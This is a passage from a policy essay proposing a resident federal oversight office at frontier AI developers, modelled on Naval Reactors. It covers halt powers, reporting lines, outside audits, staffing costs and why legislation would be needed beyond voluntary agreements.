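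A halt by the field office might expire after three days unless headquarters confirmed it. That would give representatives enough time to prevent immediate harm and protect the company from one overcautious person. Without such a limit, representatives might hesitate to use the power at all, because a mistake could cost the company a great deal.

The head of the field office would write to the director of the oversight agency every two weeks, and the developer's head of research would write separately. If the head of research left out the Sunday incident, the director would learn of it from the field office's letter. The field office could also report serious problems to the company's board, as the evaluators' letter proposed. Headquarters would warn other developers about faults they might share, and publish a summary that left out dangerous details and trade secrets.

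The agency would also need outside checks, because otherwise the public could not see into either the developer or the agency. GAO reviewers with security clearances could read its files, and a separate technical panel could examine its most important decisions, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee does for naval reactor designs.

Finding enough people would be harder than paying them. A field office of 100 people would cost only $50 million a year, even at $500,000 per person. But offices of this size at five developers would employ 500 people, about twice as many as Naval Reactors had in all its field offices in 2003, and the agency would need more at headquarters to direct them.

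A developer could give evaluators desks, logs, interviews, contact with the board and the right to publish without any change in the law, and Anthropic has already promised several of these. It could also sign a contract that let evaluators pause a training run. Leicht thinks the White House could get other developers to admit evaluators by phoning them, because few would risk a public fight with the administration.

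But a company can end a contract, and the next administration may not make the same decision. It would take a new law to admit overseers to a developer that refused them, to make a halt binding on a company that disagreed with it, and to stop the company or the White House from removing overseers for finding something inconvenient. The law would also have to provide steady funding and protect employees who spoke to the field office. California could do most of this for developers that operate in the state, but it could not give its evaluators federal security clearances, and Congress could override its law.
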